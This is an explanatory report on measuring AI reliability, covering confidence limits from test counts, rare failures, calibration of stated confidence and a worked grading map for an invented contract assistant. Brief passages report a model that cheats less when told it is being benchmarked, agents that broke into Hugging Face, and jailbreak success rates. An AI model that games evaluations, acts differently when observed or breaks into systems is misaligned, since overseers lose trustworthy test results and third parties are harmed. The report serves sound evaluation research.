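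These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of a handful of slightly older models had failed it. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, and the best of them solve nearly all of the prompts. The 2024 study sampled questions across a range of difficulty without selecting for failure, so the two sets of error rates are not comparable. Google's results show that the best models still occasionally fail at tasks most people find easy. They cannot show whether some broad class of easy text tasks is now free of errors, because the researchers left out prompts that all the older models had solved.

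Some visual tasks were still far beyond the leading models in mid-2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested six models on 85 puzzles that require careful looking, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Newer models may do better, and the results for any one kind of puzzle are rough because there were only five of each. The six models also tended to succeed on different puzzles, so a map of one model's errors would have been a poor guide to another's.

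Almost any user can tell in advance whether a task depends on close inspection of an image, so this is a more practical boundary than difficulty. A firm that wants an AI system to read handwritten changes on scanned leases should treat the scans as a separate region from typed contracts. It should also test each scan several times and include near-duplicates, since a model that reads a date correctly once may misread it on the next attempt.

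## What testing can establish about a region, in theory

Suppose a developer picks 300 typed German leases at random, and an AI system summarises them all acceptably. The system may still fail on other leases. A short calculation shows how often it could be failing, and the result doesn't depend on how the developer presents the test results.

### How much a clean record proves

Call the true failure rate p. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A higher p makes a clean run less likely, and testers usually reject any p that would make it less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

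p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for more than about 30 trials the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. With only 30 such trials, we can say only that it is below 10%. The 95% describes the method, not this particular system. A system that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time.

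One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the tester would need about 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to claim "below 1%". A developer who fixes the fault and repeats the same 300 tests can't use the formula, because the system has been adjusted to fit those tests. The limit is also correct only if the marking is. If the lawyer who checks the summaries notices only half the bad ones, the true limit is twice as high.

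The assumption that test cases are independent is the one most likely to fail. Testing a system on 300 leases written on 30 standard forms may show little more than testing it on 30 leases, because a system that can read one lease on a form can probably read the others. In Google's test of easy prompts, the best models' errors were similarly concentrated in a minority of prompt families.

### The cost of small regions

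A limit of 1% for all German leases could hide a type of lease that the system nearly always gets wrong, which is a reason to divide the region further. But the number of cells grows quickly. Ten features of a document, such as its length, age and scan quality, with five levels each, make 5¹⁰ cells, or about 9.8 million. At 300 tests per cell, the developer would need 2.9 billion tests. Many programs could share the marking, but most cells would contain few real documents or none. ADeLe's 18 scales, at six levels each, would make about 100 trillion cells.

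Three features at three levels make only 27 cells and 8,100 tests. The price is that each cell's average can conceal more.

A statistician might avoid some of this testing by assuming that each feature has the same effect whatever the others are. With ten features at five levels, that leaves 41 numbers to estimate instead of 9.8 million. The assumption fails when a combination of features causes errors, as with the smile detector that could work on men and on older people but not on older men.

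Even a modest map will contain some grades that are too good. If a developer ran 300 tests in each of 150 regions, and the system's true failure rate were 1% in every region, it would still pass every test in about seven of them by luck. To be 95% confident that all 150 grades are right, the developer would need about 800 tests in each region, with no failures.

### A low average and a hidden rock

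A surveyor can rule out a rock of a given size because the rock takes up space. If the sonar detects any object larger than a 2-metre cube and its bands overlap, it will find every rock that large unless the equipment fails or the crew makes a mistake. An AI system's failures have no minimum size, and changing one word in a prompt may be enough to cause one. There are 10⁸⁰ ways to arrange 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Nearly all are nonsense, but there are still too many sensible ones to test them all.

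*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the number of random tests needed to hit a rare failing input. If such inputs make up a share ε of the test material, a tester needs at least ln(1/η)/ε tests to limit the chance of missing them all to η. For a 95% chance of finding a one-in-a-million failure, that is about 3 million tests, which matches the rule of three.

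Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help in the worst case, where the failing inputs follow no pattern. In that case, 10,000 tests have at most a 1% chance of finding a failure that affects one input in a million. Real failures often follow a pattern, which is why software can find groups of questions that a model gets wrong. But a tester who finds no pattern can't conclude that no failing input exists.

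Whether a rare failure matters depends on how often people use the system and how much harm one failure does. A firm that summarises 1,000 leases a year might accept ten mistakes. If it needs to be 95% sure of a year without mistakes, the failure rate must be below about 1 in 19,500, and showing that would take about 58,000 tests with no failures.

Testers can learn more from each prompt by running it many times. A prompt that produces a refusal in one run may produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this probability for each prompt in a small test set and found that the largest values grew predictably with the number of prompts. They used the trend among the ten riskiest prompts to forecast the largest values in sets up to a thousand times larger than the test set. In tests of dangerous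 requests, they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 and were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Developers can use such forecasts to learn that dangerous outputs are likely, but the forecasts are far too rough to rule out dangerous outputs. The method also assumes that later prompts resemble the ones in the test.

### When the inputs or the model change

Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was tested very little in snow but whose owner drives only in snow. Suppose the car fails on 0.1% of ordinary drives and 20% of snowy ones, and snowy drives make up 1% of the tests. The overall failure rate in testing is about 0.3%, but this owner's is 20%. A map that graded snow separately would have shown the owner that the car is unreliable there.

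If the tests include too little snow to grade it separately, no analysis of the results can make up for the missing data. Suppose snow appears in one test drive in 10,000, and the car may or may not be 20 percentage points worse in it. After 1,000 drives, the tester has probably seen no snow at all. Srivastava's theorem then implies that, in the worst case, any estimate of the owner's risk will be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average.

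Attackers don't pick inputs at random, so a low failure rate on random inputs doesn't show that a system is safe from them. Even if only one prompt in a million causes a failure, an attacker who finds it can use it every day. Attackers can also keep trying. Gray Swan estimated that 15 attempts per scenario would defeat GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time, which corresponds to a success rate of only about 0.6% per attempt if the attempts were independent. Navigators don't ordinarily face this problem in peacetime, because nobody deliberately puts hazards in their path.

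Old test results are still a reasonable guide to where to test first after a new model version, as old survey results are after an earthquake at sea. But a developer who repeats 30 of the original 300 tests and sees no failures has new evidence only that the failure rate is below 10%. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post (peralice, 2026), reports a quick experiment in which telling Fable 5.2 that a task belonged to a benchmark cut its rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate.

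### Confidence stated with each answer

No published map can cover every input, so an alternative is to have the model output a confidence level with each answer. How useful this is depends on whether the confidence level matches the model's accuracy.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces overconfidence partly to how benchmarks award points. A right answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn none, so a model scores best by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". The first stage of training, on large amounts of text, tends to produce models whose probabilities match their accuracy. Later training can undo this, as it did with GPT-4.

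Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A correct answer earns one point, declining earns zero, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model with confidence c answers, its expected score is c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when c is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a mistake loses nine points. A model with 80% confidence would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it would score higher by declining.

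Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call a model calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration alone does not show a user which answers to check. A model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is calibrated, but its stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. For confidence to be a useful warning, it must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the model cards and technical reports they reviewed for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

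The best models can do well on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated a Brier score for each, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and both accuracy and calibration improve the score. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was newer than several of the others.

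The gaps are much larger on harder work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked the same models to judge whether each finished solution was correct. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling, recorded its confidence in each, and had it try to settle them. The analysis covers 87 of these conjectures. The ranking score in the table is the measure used for ADeLe's forecasts, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

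| Model and task | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex, programming | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, programming | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, programming | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, conjectures | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |

Someone who knows that GPT-5.2 Codex's "73%" means about 35% can correct for it. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical correction removed nearly all of that model's calibration error. But the correction requires test results from the same kind of task. And because the model hardly distinguished its successes from its failures, the corrected figure for each task would be close to the overall success rate, which a reliability map would record anyway.

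Stated confidence can also fail in a particular region without any sign to the user. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on English trivia questions, the same questions translated into Marathi (an Indian language), and 201 questions that Marathi speakers wrote from local news. The confidence GPT-5.4 stated before answering was off by an average of about 20 percentage points in English and 21 in translation, but 42 on the local questions. On those local questions, both models' confidence barely beat chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The question sets differed in other ways too, so local knowledge may not be the whole explanation. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also found that the overconfidence of small open models depended on the task.

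A map could show that a model is unreliable on local Marathi news before anyone asked it a question, but only if the map's makers had thought to test that topic. A map that graded "Marathi" only on translated trivia could also miss the problem. Maps can also mark a region as unassessed, whereas a model asked for its confidence will usually give a number even where nobody has checked how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

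Stated confidence is more useful than a map for telling answers apart within a region. If the system generally reads scanned leases well but one scan has a smudged date, only a signal attached to that answer can flag the problem. Stated confidence is also available for inputs that no mapmaker anticipated and from the first day of a new version, though users can't know how far to trust that confidence until someone tests the version.

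Models' stated confidence may become better calibrated. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contained well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but their stated confidence hardly reflected it. Bringing the two into line reduced the calibration error. In *CALIBER* (2026), training on mathematics problems also improved calibration on science and trivia questions, but the results were less clear on a much harder set of factual questions.

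### The case against the chart analogy

A critic could argue that chart grades work only because the seabed is a physical surface, so a sounding reveals something about the depth a few metres away. With prompts, there is no guarantee that a model that handles one lease will handle the next, however similar they look. A grade would then describe only the documents that testers tried, and its resemblance to a chart grade would lead people to trust it too much.

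*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. A statistician can guarantee that 95% of these ranges will be right on average, without assuming anything about how the drug's effect varies between patients. But the ranges could all be wrong for patients under 25, as long as they were right often enough for everyone else. Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee 95% for each individual, because nobody can rule out that the drug's effect changes abruptly at exactly that patient's characteristics. A 95% guarantee for every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients is hardly more practical, since it requires ranges about as wide as those needed for a 99.5% guarantee across all patients. *Conditional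 predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) still treats such limits as fundamental.

The critic is right about individual inputs, but Barber and colleagues also show that useful guarantees are possible for a restricted set of groups, such as patients similar to the one in the room. These guarantees become harder to obtain as the set grows more complex. A map whose 27 regions are fixed before testing gives this limited kind of guarantee. It covers a region's average performance on inputs like those in the test, not the result for any single lease.

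Most chart grades don't rule out hidden dangers, but navigators still have reason to treat a D area differently from a B area. A reliability map can't match the full search behind an A1 grade, except perhaps where there are few enough possible inputs to test them all, such as a list of 500 product codes.

Coarse grades can guide caution even when their numbers are wrong, as long as their order is roughly right. In the experiment with conjectures, the model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, and only 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are too few to measure the advantage precisely, and some of the solutions shared a method, but a mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done well to choose those.

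The same reasoning applies to a firm with 1,000 contracts and time to check 200 of them. Suppose its map puts the failure rate at 2% for 800 short contracts and 20% for 200 long ones, which implies 56 errors. Checking 200 at random would catch about 11 of them, and checking the long ones would catch 40. If the true rates were 4% and 30%, the map would be badly wrong, but checking the long contracts would still be the better choice. If a single mistake could ruin the firm, however, someone has to check every answer, or the firm should not give the work to the system.

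## A worked reliability map for one AI system

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that reads commercial contracts and summarises what each party has to do. Everything in this example is invented, including the test results and customers. Lawyers checked 1,000 of the assistant's summaries and found 15 failures, meaning summaries that missed or misstated an obligation. The company advertises 98.5% accuracy and says the assistant works in English, German and Polish.

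The company sorts contracts by language and by length: short (up to 20 pages), medium (21 to 100) and long (over 100). This makes nine input regions, or cells.

| Invented test results | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 failures in 600 | 0 in 300 | 12 in 40 |
| German | 0 in 60 | No tests | No tests |
| Polish | No tests | No tests | No tests |

The assistant failed on 30% of the long English contracts, but these made up only 4% of the tests, so they barely lowered the average. Five of the nine cells have no tests. A law firm in Warsaw would learn nothing from the 98.5% average about how the assistant handles Polish contracts.

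### From test counts to grades

The grade should depend on the upper 95% limit, the highest failure rate that is plausible given the test results. Ranking the cells by observed failure rate would put short German contracts (0%) ahead of short English ones (0.5%), even though the lawyers checked ten times as many English ones.

| Grade | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 2% |
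| 2 | 2% to just under 5% |
| 3 | 5% or more |
| U | No tests |

For the 60 short German contracts, which had no failures, the formula in the previous section gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%.

If there were failures, the limit is the failure rate p at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. For short English contracts, the chance of three or fewer failures in 600 tests has to equal 5%:

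Σ C(600, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, adding the terms for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

C(600, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the 600 tests fail. The solution is about 1.3%. The spreadsheet formula for it is BETA.INV(0.95, failures + 1, passes), which here is BETA.INV(0.95, 4, 597).

| Cell | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Upper limit | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1 |
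| English, medium | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 1 |
| German, short | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% | 2 |
| English, long | 40 | 12 | 30% | 44% | 3 |
| Each of the other five | 0 | – | – | – | U |

The cut-offs of 2% and 5% are a matter of judgment. A firm that handles large mergers may want stricter ones, and it can regrade every cell if the company publishes the counts.

The table also shows that the company could have distributed its tests better. A cell needs at least 59 tests without a failure to get a grade 2, and 149 to get a grade 1. Short English contracts would have kept their grade 1 with three failures in about 390 tests. The company could have used the other 210 tests to run 59 in each of three untested cells.

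### Keeping "too few tests" apart from "often wrong"

The grading rule has a flaw. Suppose the company tries five medium German contracts and the assistant gets them all right. The upper limit on the error rate would be 45%, so the cell would move from U to grade 3, the same grade as long English contracts. A reader could easily conclude that the assistant is bad at medium German contracts, although it has passed every test so far.

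A cell should therefore stay at U until it has 59 tests, unless its failures already show that the assistant is unreliable there. Long English contracts had only 40 tests, but the assistant failed 12 of them, which would almost never happen if its true failure rate were 5%. The map also keeps the evidence in separate fields, so people and software can read the reason for each grade.

| Field (invented entries) | English, long | German, medium |
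|---|---|---|
| Tests | 40 | 5 |
| Failures | 12 | 0 |
| Failure rate | 30% | 0% |
| Date of last test | 14 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| Model version | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Grade | 3 | U |
| Reason | Often wrong | Too few tests |

When the company moves to version 4.2, every cell goes back to U until someone repeats the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, similarly calls for findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop holding. The company can avoid an interruption by testing the new version on fresh contracts before customers switch to it.

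The test date is useful when something other than the model changes. If Germany reformed its lease law in 2027, tests from 2026 would be a poor guide to leases written under the new law.

### A check before the contract reaches the model

Most users of electronic charts in the IHO's 2011 survey did not use the display of confidence grades, and the company can expect few customers to consult a table. Its software can do this for them before it passes a contract to the model:

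1. It counts the pages and detects the language of each one. If the contract mixes languages, the software uses the cell with the worst grade.
2. If the length is close to a boundary, say 95 pages, it takes the worse of the two neighbouring grades. (The Pazifik's route check needed a similar margin.)
3. If the map's results come from a different version of the model, it treats the cell as U.
4. It passes contracts in grades 1 and 2 to the model. It sends those in grade 3 or U to a lawyer, or refuses them if no lawyer is available.

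Suppose a manager uploads a 140-page English supply agreement late on a Friday. The software sends it to a lawyer with the message "English, over 100 pages: 12 failures in 40 tests". On page 118, the lawyer finds that the agreement will renew for five years unless the customer cancels by Monday. When the company later runs the agreement through the assistant, the summary omits this clause. Without the check, the assistant would have written a fluent summary on Friday, and a manager who remembered the 98.5% would probably have relied on it.

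If the agreement had a 12-page English main text and a 128-page German annex, software that checked only the first page would classify it as an English contract. A scanned contract has no cell in this map, so the software should treat it as untested. An employee in a hurry might split a long contract into seven short files. The software could detect some of these files by looking for missing title pages or clause numbering that starts at 14.

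The company could instead tell the model to decline contracts outside its tested regions, but this would be less dependable. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether 20 models with downloadable weights would refuse requests outside their assigned job. The models often failed to refuse requests that superficially resembled permitted ones. Newer models may do better, but ordinary code that counts pages works the same way every time.

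To see how much work the check would create, suppose a law firm uploads 1,000 contracts a month:

| Contracts | Number | Sent to |
|---|---|---|
| English, short | 500 | Model |
| English, medium | 250 | Model |
| German, short | 100 | Model |
| English, long | 60 | Lawyer |
| Untested cells | 90 | Lawyer |

At the failure rates in the tests, the assistant would have got about 18 of the long English contracts wrong. It would get two or three of the 850 that go to the model wrong, or about 14 at the upper limits. Nobody can predict how many of the other 90 it would have got wrong.

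### Existing proposals

None of the templates and methods described here combines all the parts of this map, but most of the parts exist somewhere. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) comes closest to separating the result from the strength of the evidence. It maps a model's capabilities for a single application and records an evidence level beside each measured value. For example, the finalists in a chatbot comparison scored between 0.977 and 0.995 for correctness, but the evidence level for this ability was mostly low because no objective test exists for a good free-text answer. The contract map has the same weakness, since it depends on lawyers' judgment. However, the rows in *Beyond Leaderboards* are abilities, so a user could not look up how reliable a model is on a 140-page contract.

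*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces published scores back to the tests behind them. If someone reports that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, the card shows that the score comes from the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500. The software covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, but it can only divide results into categories that the benchmark's makers chose, and few benchmarks sort contracts by length.

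Two templates for evaluation reports appeared in late 2025. One, *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), has 27 questions about how a test works, such as who judged the answers and where the test material came from. A completed factsheet describes the test and does not grade the model, but it would help a customer decide how far to trust the contract map's counts.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to list the languages they tested. Its sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, lists 63 languages but doesn't break down the scores by language. The safety section contains only "N.A.", so a reader can't tell whether the developer ran no safety tests or ran some and did not report them.

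In July 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, published a draft template, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which it hopes will become the basis for an international standard. Evaluation results are optional in the basic version and recommended in a more detailed one. Confidence intervals and separate scores for different groups of inputs are optional even in the detailed version. The draft recommends that developers report performance limits that testing has revealed and that users might not notice. A developer who tests very little will therefore have few limits to report, and the template has no field for untested regions.

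The draft allows anyone to write a "profile", a version for a particular field that adds entries or makes optional ones compulsory. A lawyers' association could write one for contract software that requires test counts by language and length, and a U in every empty cell. This is probably the easiest way to introduce a reliability map, because developers could keep the rest of the template.

Some proposals define the conditions in which a system should work but don't grade its reliability within them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) suggests borrowing the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, meaning the conditions a car is designed to handle, such as types of road and weather. The contract company could declare long contracts outside its system's domain, but it would still need the tests to know that it should exclude them.

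Aerospace engineers trust an aerodynamic model within the range of speeds and angles where it has matched wind-tunnel tests, and treat anything beyond that as extrapolation. An AI system could grade its coverage in a similar way by giving each answer three scores: how much training data it has on the topic, how close the question is to that data, and how stable the answer is when the wording changes. Multiplying scores of 95%, 75% and 50%, for instance, would give an overall confidence of 36%.

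Labels like these could cover questions that no tester had tried. But the scores are probably related to one another, so multiplying them could give a misleading total. Outsiders also can't calculate the first two scores without the developer's training data. Someone would still have to check that the labels are calibrated, which requires the same kind of testing as the contract map.

### Objections to the design

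#### The developer marks its own work

The company ran the tests and published the grades, so a customer may reasonably suspect it of exaggeration. Ordinary benchmark results have the same problem. In the collection that Reuel and colleagues examined, 98.2% of the pairings of a model and a benchmark had a result from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Different test settings may explain some of these differences, but a reader can't tell which figure to believe.

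Self-grading can still be useful. Hydrographic offices grade their own charts, and customers can detect a gross exaggeration with a few tests. If the company gave a grade 1 to long English contracts, where the system fails 30% of the time, a firm that tried ten of its own would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Smaller exaggerations are harder to catch. If the true failure rate in a grade 1 cell were 4%, the firm would see a failure in ten contracts only about a third of the time.

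#### Pressure to grade generously

Grading by formula leaves less room for generosity than a verdict such as "suitable for legal work", but someone still has to decide what counts as a failure. With one failure in 60, short German contracts would have had an upper limit of 7.7% and a grade 3. A lawyer who excused one doubtful summary could therefore change whether the software lets the whole cell through. Two lawyers should mark each summary independently, and the company should keep the summaries so that others can check them. It should also fix the number of tests in advance, so that it can't stop testing after a lucky run.

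Outside graders may also feel pressure if the developer pays them or supplies what they need. In 2026, the independent evaluator METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used one of OpenAI's models and about $400,000 of free credits from the company. An evaluator that needs such help has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, though this does not show that METR softened its findings.

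Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that staff wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. Graders would then depend less on any one company for their income, though they would still depend on the industry as a whole.

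#### Regions drawn to flatter

The company could improve its map by merging the three English cells, without changing any results. The merged cell would have 15 failures in 940 tests, an upper limit of 2.4% and a grade of 2. The software would then pass every long English contract to the model, including the 140-page agreement.

The best protection is for someone other than the company to define the cells before testing starts. Customers should also be able to see which contracts each cell contains. If 550 of the 600 short English contracts were confidentiality agreements, customers would learn little from the grade about leases. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) found this pattern in language model research, where a field can look well covered even though most studies test one narrow skill.

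Software can help find gaps that nobody thought to list. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that tracks which concepts become active inside a model as it processes test questions. The method marks a concept as missing if it is almost never active in a set of benchmarks. Run on the 600 contracts, it might show that none mentions a personal guarantee.

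#### Warnings that users learn to ignore

The law firm in the example sees no warning on 85% of its contracts, because the software passes them straight to the model. At a firm in Warsaw, the software would refer nearly every contract to a lawyer, and staff would soon want to switch off the check, much as ships' officers silenced alarms. On this evidence, the Warsaw firm should not have bought the assistant for Polish work, so the map would be more useful before the purchase than afterwards.

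Referrals can also supply the missing tests. While a lawyer reads a referred contract as usual, the software can run the assistant in the background and hide its summary until the lawyer has finished. The lawyer then compares the summary with their own reading. If 30 of the 90 untested contracts each month are medium German ones, that cell will have its 59 tests within two months. Employees should need a colleague's approval to override the check, and the firm should record each override.

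#### Help for attackers

Amironesei and Dunietz note that evaluation results can help malicious users as well as customers. But a dishonest supplier who reads this map gains little by hiding a clause in a long English contract, because the software sends those contracts to a lawyer.

Cells with good grades are more tempting targets for a supplier who wants to hide a damaging clause. If the supplier knows that no lawyer reads short English contracts, it could put the clause in a 19-page one and word it to mislead the assistant. The grade of 1 doesn't apply to such a contract, because it is based on ordinary ones. The firm should therefore have lawyers read a random sample of the contracts that pass the check, and every contract above a certain value.

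The company can publish its test counts but keep the test contracts and failed summaries private. More secrecy is justified for dangerous abilities. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises a discussion in which evaluators saw a tension between being open about methods and the risk of helping others reproduce worrying capabilities. They expected this tension to matter less for ordinary capabilities, and reading contracts is clearly one of those.

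### Who could grade independently

Governments have begun to create a role for outside assessors, mainly to check safety and legal compliance. California's SB 813 takes effect in January 2027 and sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says these bodies will have to show expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. The state has until January 2028 to certify them. A companion law creates a public register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Illinois already requires audits of AI developers, but Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the law describes does not yet exist.

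In September 2026, the White House and several large AI companies agreed to an accord calling for outside assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may do them or what independence requires. An assessor could agree to examine only a few matters, and customers might mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the contract map shows that the danger is real, since a truthful report on only short and medium English contracts would contain nothing worse than a grade 1.

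An outside report should therefore state how much the assessor verified. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for this. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company, and the top two are not yet feasible. The contract map could list the assurance level beside the number of tests, so that customers could distinguish a grade based on the company's own counts from one that an outsider had reproduced.

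NIST could grade some systems. It has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will begin with models that work with images and text. But a national agency is unlikely to test every contract assistant, or to have many Polish leases to test them on.

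A group of law firms would probably be the best grader for this product. They have the contracts and the lawyers to judge the summaries, and they have no reason to be generous to a tool they may have to rely on. The group could adapt NIST's draft method for organisations that want to build their own tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

Each firm could run the tests on its own computers and share only the number of tests and failures in each cell, so none would have to show the others its confidential contracts. Six firms with ten medium German contracts each would have 60 tests between them, enough for a grade 2 if the assistant made no mistakes. They would first have to agree on what counts as a failure, because a total is misleading if one firm excuses an omission that another would count.
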